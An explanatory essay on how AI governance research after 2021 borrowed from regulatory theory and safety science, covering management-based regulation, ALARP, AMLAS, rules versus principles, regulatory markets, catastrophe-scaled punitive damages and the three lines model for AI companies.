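# How AI governance research took up regulatory theory and safety science after 2021

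## AI governance research in 2021 and the disciplines within reach

AI governance is the study of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Part of the field concentrates on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. From about 2021, researchers in that part began to borrow from two older fields, regulatory theory and safety science. Regulatory theory is the study of how rule-makers design, supervise and enforce rules, and of how firms respond. Safety science is the study and practice of preventing accidents in hazardous systems such as reactors, chemical plants and aircraft. Over the same years, some lawyers, safety engineers and scholars of regulation began to study frontier AI themselves.

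In 2021, AI governance research was a young, small field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and found no significant volume of work on AI policy before 2018, then two years of strong growth. They ranked journals for technical AI safety and for AI ethics, but the numbers for governance were too low for a meaningful ranking. They added that much of the interesting work in and around AI safety appeared only as preprints or blog posts, which made people more likely to reinvent one another's ideas.

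### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda of about fifty pages, shows most clearly what the field meant to study. Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute that had long worked on the consequences of very advanced AI. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said the group had "almost a dozen" people. Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* still described the field as "in its infancy".

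Dafoe defined AI governance as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". He assigned the technical questions of how to build such systems to AI safety, and the institutions around them to governance. He wrote for readers who prioritize extreme risks, and he named four: tools of surveillance and persuasion that entrench totalitarian rule, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and competition that slowly forces everyone to give up what they care about.

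Dafoe's agenda has three clusters, which he explained by comparison with building a new city. The technical landscape, which corresponds to the price and strength of steel, covers what AI could do, how soon, and what it would cost to make it safe. AI politics, which corresponds to the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, covers inequality, surveillance, industrial policy and the danger of an international race in which rivals cut corners on safety. Ideal governance, which corresponds to the master plan, covers the values a global order ought to serve and the institutions that could serve them. Dafoe admitted this last cluster was the least developed.

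He also named the disciplines he wanted help from. For the technical landscape, these were AI, economic modelling, statistics, forecasting, the history of technology, and even neuroscience and evolution. For AI politics, he wanted specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security. For ideal governance, he turned to scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion, and to political science and political economy for the design of institutions. He advised learning and recruiting from those last two disciplines "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". The announcement of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk he gave at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), called more broadly for "the full body of social science and policy expertise". Regulatory theory and safety engineering appear in none of the agenda's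 lists.

Dafoe came near both regulatory theory and safety science. One of his open questions was about a "safety production function", which relates a developer's inputs (money, talent, computing power, time for evaluation, norms of reporting risks) to the safety of the result. He considered the problem easy if safety adds 1 to 10 per cent to the cost of development. He put nuclear power plants, and perhaps advanced AI, in a middle bracket of 10 to 100 per cent. Above that, building a safe superintelligence would resemble a moon landing without a single test launch. He also sketched an international agency that would set safety standards, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. But he treated compliance mostly as a matter between states, and said much less about how a government gets the firms on its territory to comply.

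### Three ways to regulate a firm

In regulatory theory, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A regulator can step in when the firm plans, when it acts, or when it produces an output.

Prescriptive regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer called "technology-based", specifies the action to take. For example, a housing code may require landlords to fit a smoke alarm on every floor, and an inspector only has to count the alarms. Performance-based regulation specifies the result and leaves the method open. A city may limit how loud a bar can be at the neighbours' windows after eleven at night, and the bar can comply by thickening its walls or booking a quieter band. Management-based regulation governs a firm's planning. The firm must identify its own hazards, write its own rules for controlling them, and follow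 those rules.

Food safety is an everyday example. American inspectors had long checked meat by sight and smell, a method known in the trade as "poke and sniff", which is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry firms to adopt a procedure called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. The firm draws a flow chart of what happens to the food after it enters the plant and lists what could go wrong at each step. It then identifies the points where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level; for a sausage maker, one might be the temperature inside the cooker. For each point the firm sets a limit, decides how often to check it, and states in advance what it will do if a check fails. It keeps records, which government inspectors read. The inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they can later find it inadequate.

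The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration imposed a similar duty in 1992 on firms that handle dangerous chemicals. Regulators had begun looking for new methods after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. These firms must analyse what could go wrong in each process, write procedures for normal operation and emergencies, certify those procedures every year, and audit compliance every three years.

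Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach works best when firms differ greatly and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome. A single prescribed technology will not suit every plant, a limit on results is of little use to a regulator who cannot observe them, and the firm usually knows most about its own risks. The drawback is that nobody has settled what "good management" consists of, so the regulator gets drawn into the firm's affairs at several stages. Coglianese and Nash were more skeptical in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. They granted that such strategies can yield positive results, but thought the results too small or too unreliable for society to rely mainly on these strategies for environmental protection.

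### Hazard, risk and what remains

Safety science supplies much of what goes into such a plan. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a field that covers engineering, team behaviour, organisational culture and the construction of safety arguments. Practitioners usually identify hazards, assess, control and monitor the risk from each, set an acceptable level of risk, and document each step.

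A hazard is a potential source of harm. Chlorine stored at a plant beside a town is a hazard even if nothing ever goes wrong. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, insists on both in *ALARP "at a glance"*. In an invented example, an unprotected chlorine tank has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a leak that kills ten residents. Gas detectors and automatic valves reduce that chance to 1 in 1,000. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

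British law lets the owner stop reducing a risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the gain. HSE gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, which is obviously disproportionate, and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which is obviously proportionate.

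Most real cases fall somewhere between. Suppose an enclosure around the chlorine tank would cut the chance of the fatal leak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year. On average it would save 10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.009 lives a year, or 0.27 lives over thirty years. If we value each death averted at £2 million and don't discount future benefits, the enclosure is worth £540,000. If it costs £3 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

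ALARP may still require the plant to build the enclosure, because it favours safety and the cost can be several times the benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. HSE has no formula for how many times, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis reports rules of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 10, the ceiling for the enclosure is £5.4 million and the plant has to build it, but with a factor of 2, the ceiling is £1.08 million and it does not. The result therefore depends on a judgement about which factor to use, and HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis settle the matter alone.

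Usually nobody does this calculation. Inspectors compare the plant with recognised good practice, and reserve the longer reasoning for complex cases and for new technologies that have no good practice yet. ALARP also allows some risk to remain. The enclosed tank still has its 1-in-10,000 chance, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where a firm has done everything the law requires.

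All of this assumes that engineers can list the important hazards in advance, which the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Serious accidents should be expected in such systems, and extra safeguards may just add complexity. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran under similar conditions with remarkably few disasters. They credited the organisations' constant training, back-up systems, close attention to small errors, and readiness to let the person who knows most take charge in an emergency. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both accounts against the safety record of American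 nuclear weapons and found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow. The dispute affects what is worth copying from other industries, because if Perrow is right, even an excellent procedure cannot prevent one kind of accident.

### Work on AI before frontier AI

Researchers in both disciplines were already working on AI in 2021, mostly on systems with a single defined task. That February, engineers at the University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components in cars, medical devices and other autonomous systems. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

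One example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The engineers begin with the whole vehicle and ask what the machine-learning component must do to keep it safe. When the car is 50 metres away, the component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The engineers then translate this into a requirement they can measure in the model's output. Every box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. That requirement guides data collection, training and testing, and the last stage checks the model once it is inside the vehicle. The team may return to an earlier stage after a bad result at any point. Each stage also ends with a written argument for why the evidence supports the safety claim. Together these arguments form the component's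 safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

Other engineers soon used the method. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 separate pieces of safety evidence from the process. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists separate work in aviation: guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on machine learning that assists a human, and a report on certification from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research body.

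Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged that AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from domain experts or regulators. It mainly addresses supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples before deployment, and it requires a description of the environment in which the system will operate. A general-purpose language model, which people use in settings its developer never described, was well outside that scope.

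Legal scholars had also started writing about AI early. In 2012, Bryant Walker Smith examined whether automated vehicles were legal in the United States and concluded that they probably were. In 2019, Cary Coglianese, who had helped define management-based regulation, wrote with David Lehr about whether government agencies that rely on machine-learning algorithms can meet legal transparency requirements. Juric and colleagues put that article and Dafoe's agenda in the same row of a table when they listed surveys of AI policy.

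### Four degrees of reconnection

Appearing in the same table is only a weak connection between two fields. Claims that fields have come together can mean very different things, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of connection.

*Shared words* is the lowest degree. Governance researchers use a term from the older discipline, such as "safety case", whether or not they mean the same thing by it. *Cited works* means they also cite the literature behind the term. Dafoe did this in 2018, citing Perrow in a footnote to a passage on the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off American markets. *Joint authorship* means people from both sides write together, so a specialist can object to a misuse before publication. *Changed practice* means a developer, auditor or regulator does something it would not otherwise have done, such as analysing hazards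 before training a model or refusing to deploy one. This degree matters most for safety and is the hardest to establish, because much of the evidence is inside companies and a company may have had other reasons to change.

The degrees need not occur in this order. A safety engineer who joins an AI company might change its procedures without anyone citing a paper. Conversely, Feakins and colleagues found that work on safety cases for frontier AI cites the older literature but differs greatly from the practice of the industries it came from.

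## Legal scholars and regulatory theorists, from 2021

In January 2021, ten researchers, most of them lawyers, set out which problems they thought legal scholars should work on. In *Legal Priorities Research*, Winter, Schuett and colleagues argued that the choice of problem matters a great deal and that legal scholars had neglected it. They chose four areas to start with: artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, institutional design, and research on legal research itself. They considered space governance and animal law candidates for later.

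They wrote on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, which came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The project traced its origins to the movement's group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project*, the launch post that Jonas Schuett published in August 2020, names four founders. Christoph Winter, who led the project, taught law at ITAM in Mexico City and had a post at Harvard. Eric Martínez was at MIT and Schuett at Goethe University Frankfurt. Cullen O'Keefe worked at OpenAI and was affiliated with Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), so the lawyers had a link to the existing field from the start.

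The Legal Priorities Project's first money came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of Effective Giving, which counsels donors. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, later recommended $170,000 for general support, and a separate Open Philanthropy grant of $75,000 supported a summer fellowship in law and AI. The project's interests were still broad in early 2023. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* lists $34,000 from that February for research on lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety. The project was also small. In 2022 it had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, who produced seven peer-reviewed papers.

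The project then dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says the change came about because the staff had come to see AI as the most important legal problem of the time and found little rigorous legal research on it. One team now works on American law and another on European law, chiefly the duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models. A third works on longer-range ideas such as "Law-Following AI". LawAI says it has had significant influence on how the EU puts its rules into practice, though it has an interest in saying so. Former fellows have taken jobs at the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and the leading AI companies, so LawAI may have as much influence through them as through its papers.

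In 2023, O'Keefe, Schuett and 22 others addressed what a legislature should write in a law about AI, a question that an agenda for legal research does not answer.

### Rules and principles

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had 24 authors from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, several universities and think tanks, and the law firm Akin Gump. It gave three reasons why frontier models need rules of their own. Dangerous abilities can emerge during training without the developer noticing. Once a model is in wide use, the developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. And models spread quickly, for instance through theft or open release, to people who can get around the safeguards.

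A government would therefore need what they called building blocks: safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and a way to make them comply. Companies, academics and civil society would write the standards together and revise them often. Visibility would come from disclosure, audits and whistleblower protections.

Anderljung and colleagues described increasingly strict measures for ensuring compliance. The least strict is for companies to certify themselves voluntarily, which the authors thought insufficient for frontier models. A stricter option is to let a supervisory authority name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market, as financial regulators do. The strictest is to require a company to have a licence before it releases a model widely, and perhaps before it trains one.

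Licences to develop a product are rarer than licences to sell one, which are common and which drug makers have long needed, but the paper cited precedents. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who handle certain highly dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and submit to inspections. The paper gave two reasons for licensing AI development: someone could steal a model before its release, and companies often use new models internally first. A development licence might require good security, a register of incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper suggested that this could be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and warned that premature rules could entrench immature practices.

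Whichever level of regulation a government chooses, whoever drafts the requirements must decide how detailed to make them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) drew on decades of debate about this question among scholars of regulation such as Julia Black, Louis Kaplow and Cass Sunstein.

A rule prescribes or forbids a specific behaviour, such as driving faster than 70 miles per hour on the motorway. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves the driver to interpret it. Drivers can check their speed against a fixed limit on the dashboard, and the police can check it with a camera, but the limit is the same in thick fog as in clear weather. A reasonable speed can be lower in fog, but someone has to judge each case, and the driver cannot be sure in advance what the judgement will be.

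Schuett and colleagues took most of their list of advantages and drawbacks from a 2018 paper that Christopher Decker wrote for the British government. Rules are cheap to enforce and give companies certainty. But they also encourage box-ticking, and a company can obey their wording while defeating their purpose. The standard example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in tests but exceeded them on the road. Principles go out of date more slowly and leave companies room to invent better safeguards. But they cost more to enforce, make it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and give regulators wide discretion that they may use arbitrarily.

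Most laws fall between the two, and a single law can be exact on one point and vague on the next. Schuett and colleagues therefore proposed setting the level of detail separately for each requirement, starting with the most detail that requirement can bear. That depends on how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and whether their interests already match the public's. If nobody knows what reduces the risk, a detailed rule will probably require the wrong thing.

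They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. The best candidate has the relevant expertise, can update the text quickly, and has no strong incentive to get it wrong. The choice also depends on whether a higher body can oversee the work. A regulator may hesitate to delegate to a standards body that industry dominates, particularly if it cannot take the power back.

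Schuett and colleagues tested these questions on nine safety practices that the British government had listed before its AI Safety Summit in 2023. They concluded that duties to report information to the government can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what a government needs to know and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Security duties fall in the middle, because attacks on AI systems are a new subject but national security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets. A duty to adopt a frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and when it applies which safeguards) should stay abstract for now, because experts disagree widely about which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities.

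The choice between principles and rules is clearest in testing requirements. A principle might require developers to use adequate methods to test what their systems can do. A rule might require a developer, before release, to put 200 specified virology questions to the model three times each, and to withhold the model if it answers more than 60 per cent correctly. (The numbers are invented.) Schuett and colleagues also describe a version in between, which would name the kinds of capability to test for and require developers to involve independent testers and take the results into account when deciding whether to release the model.

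The exact version is difficult because of elicitation, the evaluators' term for drawing out a model's abilities through better prompts, extra tools or further training. A model that fails a test today may pass it next month with better prompts, and the best technique varies from model to model. A developer could therefore follow the written protocol faithfully and still release a dangerous system. Under the principle, the regulator can object that the developer used outdated methods, but it must then show that those methods were inadequate, which requires people who know the current ones.

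They advised starting with principles and supervising developers closely. Developers would have to keep risk at an acceptable level, and regulators would examine how they did so, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice. Developers might have to submit a safety case before each release, and some regulators could even work permanently in the developers' offices. Independent parties would test the models and check that companies followed their own policies. Meanwhile, governments would urgently hire and train people, and the requirements would become more exact as good practice emerged.

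Schuett and colleagues listed the assumptions behind this advice and conceded that a regime with more rules might be better if any of them failed. Several are hard to dispute: people understand the risks poorly, safety practices are young, and companies as rich as OpenAI and Google can tolerate some legal uncertainty. They acknowledged that one assumption could support either approach. If developers' interests diverge from the public's, one might want strict rules because developers will interpret principles in their own favour, or principles because developers will game strict rules.

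The argument depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. This is often true in other fields, since people can recognize poor work without knowing how to do it well. It is less obvious for model testing. Schuett and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff are uniquely well placed to draw out its model's abilities, and they give this as a reason for government not to write the test. But the staff's advantage is equally a reason to doubt that a government can tell when the developer has tested badly. Supervision then depends on building up regulators' expertise fast enough, which Schuett and colleagues recommend, and on outside testers.

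They also compared the plan with American nuclear regulation, which went in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. But they noted that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military built the first reactors, whereas in AI most of the expertise is inside the companies.

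### Management-based regulation for AI

When this vocabulary moved into AI governance, Schuett and colleagues used "principle-based" as a broad term that also covers performance-based and management-based regulation, though they noted that some scholars think the labels differ in substance. In 2003, Coglianese and Lazer had treated performance-based and management-based regulation as separate categories. Both kinds can be exact. For example, a noise limit for a bar is as exact as a speed limit, and a duty to keep a written safety plan can specify who signs it and how often.

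Nobody can yet measure whether a frontier AI developer has kept risk at an acceptable level, so a regulator cannot yet check compliance with a rule that requires this result. If the rule instead requires planning, by having the developer write and follow a frontier safety framework, the regulator can at least read the plan. Coglianese and Lazer had recommended management-based rules for this situation.

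Cary Coglianese applied the argument to AI himself in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), written with the computer scientist Colton Crum for the journal *Risk Analysis*. They objected to the guardrail metaphor that politicians often use when calling for AI regulation. A guardrail is a fixed barrier beside a known road. They argued that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for anyone to know in advance where barriers should go, and that fixed barriers would also block useful applications nobody has thought of yet. They preferred the metaphor of a leash, which lets a dog explore as long as someone keeps a firm grip on the other end.

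The leash that Coglianese and Crum propose for AI is a planning duty like the one American meat plants already have. They apply the argument to AI in general, not only to frontier models. Their examples include self-driving cars that crash, social media that may drive users to suicide, and software that discriminates. They found management-based elements in several early attempts to regulate AI, and concluded that governments had already begun to move in this direction.

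The leash metaphor also shows where the approach can fail, because a leash works only if someone holds it. A careless company will miss some of its own hazards, and a dishonest one can write an impressive plan and ignore it. To catch these failures, the regulator needs inspectors who can tell a real analysis from one written for show. Coglianese knew this objection well from his earlier, more skeptical work with Jennifer Nash.

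Evidence from other industries is mixed. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) compared some 31,000 plants across American states, 14 of which had required factories to plan how they would reduce pollution. She found that plants with a duty to plan cut their toxic releases by more than the others. The factories reported those releases themselves, though, so the result depends partly on their honesty, which is itself in question. Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair (2009) studied Australian mining and found that the required safety systems tended to become a ritual where workers and managers did not trust each other.

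Factories often save money on materials when they plan to cut pollution, so they have some reason to plan in earnest. A frontier AI developer that discovers a serious hazard, however, faces a delay while its competitors go ahead. Bennear's result therefore probably overstates what the same planning duty would achieve in AI without a strong inspectorate.

### Regulatory markets

Governments that lack the experts to supervise AI companies could pay others to do it, or require the companies to pay them. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Toronto who also advised OpenAI, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), after Clark had co-founded Anthropic.

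The government keeps the political decision of how much risk the public should have to accept. It might, for example, limit the number of injuries commercial drones may cause per million flights. Private firms then apply for a licence to act as regulators, and must convince the government that their methods would keep injuries within that limit. Every drone operator must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises breaches. The government checks whether each regulator's clients stay within the limit, and withdraws the regulator's licence if they do not.

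Clark and Hadfield used drones as their example in 2019. They were worried about adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an image or object so that an AI system misreads it. They argued that a government office would struggle to keep up with new attacks, while a private regulator could hire engineers at market salaries and win clients from its rivals by finding a cheap way to detect attacks. Competition would then produce better methods of regulation, as it does better drones.

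Companies choose their regulator and pay its fees, so they may pick the most lenient one, which could lead to a race to the bottom. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings of their own securities, and agencies gave top ratings to bundles of mortgages that later collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark propose licensing AI regulators to deter them from being lax. Rating agencies lost little when their ratings turned out to be wrong, whereas a lax AI regulator would lose its licence and, with it, every client. Regulators would then compete on price and ingenuity, but none could let its clients exceed the limit without risking closure. For this to work, the government must be willing to withdraw a licence, and there must be enough regulators that it can close one without leaving the industry unsupervised.

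The answer is convincing for drones, which make so many flights that a bad regulator's record would soon show it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and the accidents that matter most are rare. Suppose the government will accept one disaster per thousand years of company operation. One regulator meets this standard, and another is so lax that its clients run ten times the risk. Each supervises five companies for ten years, or 50 company-years. The good regulator has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record (0.999 to the power of 50), and the lax one has a 61 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 50). After a decade, the government would most likely see that both had clean records and that one was cheaper.

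The government would therefore have to look at the regulators' methods as well as their results: how they test models, how they respond to near misses, and whether their staff are competent. It would need many of the kinds of experts that the market was supposed to let it do without, though perhaps fewer of them, since it would be inspecting a few regulators who had already done the detailed work.

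In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han built a game-theoretic model of such a market. They found that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly. Companies learn to behave safely when regulators are vigilant, so regulators stop earning bounties and lose their reason to invest in better detection. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the money when one misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. This improves incentives in the model, but it again assumes that the government can find out what the regulator missed.

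Regulatory markets would require more change in how governments work than any other proposal here, but legislators have taken an interest in them. The most visible example is California's SB 813, a bill that would have given private certifying bodies a role in AI safety.

### Damages for harm that nobody could compensate

Each of these schemes requires someone to judge a developer's precautions before any harm occurs. Liability law can leave that judgement to the developer. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including precautions regulators don't know about.

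Liability does not deter the worst disasters well. A company cannot pay for a disaster that kills millions of people, because the damages would exceed everything it owns, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no courts to sue in. A purely self-interested developer would ignore the harm it could not be made to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, tried to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

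Weil wanted courts to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, when a smaller accident brings them to court. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that showed it could have done far worse, the court would award the victims ordinary compensation and add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had imposed on everyone else. Economists of law already used similar reasoning for wrongdoers who often escape liability. If a polluter is caught one time in four, damages of four times the harm make it pay for the full harm on average. A developer would never pay in full for a catastrophe, so Weil added the unpaid amount to the damages for smaller accidents that do reach court.

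In the simplest case, with only one kind of smaller accident, the sum comes to:

punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ probability of the smaller accident

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, so its expected cost is $100 million. The model also has a 1-in-50 chance of a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. Punitive damages for that accident would be $100 million ÷ 0.02, or $5 billion, on top of the $20 million for the victims.

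Suppose a $30 million safeguard would halve both risks. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay 0.02 × $20 million = $400,000. The safeguard would save it $200,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. With the punitive damages, the developer expects to pay 0.02 × $5.02 billion, or about $100 million. The safeguard would then save about $50 million, so it is worth buying.

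A developer might try to reduce its liability by preventing only the small accident, perhaps with a patch that halves the accident's probability but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. If the court knows the new probabilities, this saves the developer almost nothing, because damages double to $10 billion and the expected payment stays at $100 million. Real systems can fail in many small ways, some of which have little to do with catastrophe. Weil therefore wanted punitive damages to apply to the kinds of accident where precautions would also reduce the larger risk.

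Weil also proposed that courts treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so that the developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Victims normally have to prove that a developer was careless, which is difficult when nobody has settled what careful AI development looks like. His other proposal was that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance.

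The insurance is meant to deal with insolvency. In the example, a start-up with $1 billion in assets cannot pay $5 billion. It can lose at most $1 billion, so it expects to pay about 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million, and a $30 million safeguard that halves this saves it only $10 million. Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", in which people with little to lose take too little care. An insurer with enough capital to cover the full award would have reason to demand the safeguard or charge the start-up for not having it. But the insurer would also have to price a risk with no claims history, and it might refuse to sell the policy. A legal duty to insure would then amount to a ban, which some people would welcome but which differs from the stated policy.

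Causation is hard to prove even for the smaller accident. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer will blame the criminal, the hospital's poor security, and perhaps another company that modified the model. Even under strict liability, the victims still have to show that the harm would not have happened without the model and that the law should attribute it to the developer.

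The punitive award is harder to set, because the court must estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert witness puts it at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $5 billion by the first estimate and $50 billion by the second. Regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how much safety to require, but they do not have to convert it into a sum that one defendant must pay.

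American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy due process. The award in the example is 250 times the compensation. Many states also allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil recognised that courts or legislatures would have to change the law.

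The method also depends on a smaller accident happening first. If a system's first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will have the chance to impose punitive damages. Developers would still feel the threat of those damages beforehand, but only for the kinds of catastrophe that smaller accidents tend to precede. Liability is therefore better suited to supplementing supervision than replacing it. Schuett and colleagues, who cited Weil's article among the possible means of enforcement, expected governments to need several at once.

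### Who came from regulatory scholarship

Coglianese had the longest record in the field, and his theory was two decades old when he and Crum applied it to AI. Hadfield had argued for private, competing regulators in her book *Rules for a Flat World* (2016), and regulatory markets for AI extended that theory. Weil, a legal scholar, had written mostly on environmental and climate law, where, as with AI, harm is enormous and spread over people who will never sue. All three brought existing ideas to AI. Coglianese and Hadfield each worked with someone who knew the technology or the industry. Coglianese worked with Crum, and Hadfield worked with Clark, a former journalist who had learned about AI at OpenAI.

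*From Principles to Rules* came from five AI governance researchers at GovAI, RAND and Oxford. Schuett had trained as a lawyer, but he and his colleagues came to the regulatory literature from AI governance, and they read widely in it. They published the paper in an Oxford handbook whose editors include the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom they thanked for comments. They also thanked Winter and others from LawAI. Three of Schuett's four co-authors (Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Leonie Koessler) appear in the acknowledgements of the Legal Priorities Project's 2021 agenda, so much of this exchange took place among people who already knew each other.

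*Frontier AI Regulation* is the clearest case of joint authorship. Hadfield was one of its 24 authors, along with the legal scholar Noam Kolt and two lawyers from Akin Gump, but people from AI governance organisations and AI companies did most of the writing and convening. Coglianese was not an author, nor were Black, Baldwin or Decker, whose work *From Principles to Rules* drew on a year later.

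## The three lines model and internal audit in AI companies, from 2022

A regulator that relies on a company's own risk plan needs a way to check whether the company follows it. Banks have their own staff do part of this checking, under an arrangement called the three lines model. In December 2022, Jonas Schuett, who co-founded the Legal Priorities Project and also worked at GovAI, proposed that AI companies adopt the model. The published version, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), addresses who in an AI company should be responsible for which part of risk management, but not how to measure the risks.

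### Three lines in a bank

The model's origins are obscure. Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, to sport and to quality control. He thinks the first explicit reference probably came in 2003, in either a report by Britain's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl.

In a bank, the first line is the staff who bring in revenue, such as those who make loans. They are also responsible for managing the risk that borrowers won't repay. The second line is the risk and compliance departments, which give the first line expert advice and challenge it when it manages risk badly. The third line is internal audit, which makes no loans and sets no lending policy. It checks whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

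The first two lines belong to management. Internal audit, the third, reports directly to the board of directors, usually to its audit committee. Most directors on that committee work part-time, and they learn about the bank mainly from the executives they oversee, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal audit gives them a second source, and its head tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how much risk the bank is running.

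The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, published the best-known version of the model in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". It dropped "of defense" in July 2020, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA 2020). The new version has six principles, which companies can adapt to their circumstances. CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, a guide from the province's accountancy body, notes that it also gives the board a larger place. The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a briefing for members in Britain and Ireland, called the changes "not radical" and said the role of internal auditors had not changed.

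Schuett used the 2020 version of the model but kept its old name, "three lines of defense". The name suits his purpose, since he wanted to prevent harm to society and was less interested in risks to the company.

### The same lines in an AI company

Schuett's first line is the teams that research and build AI. They identify the risks of their models, estimate how likely and severe those risks are, and reduce them, for example through further training or limits on who can use the model. Responsibility for this work starts with the manager of an AI product at a large technology company, or with the researcher who leads a project at a smaller lab. It rises through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advised against splitting responsibility between two executives because that dilutes it.

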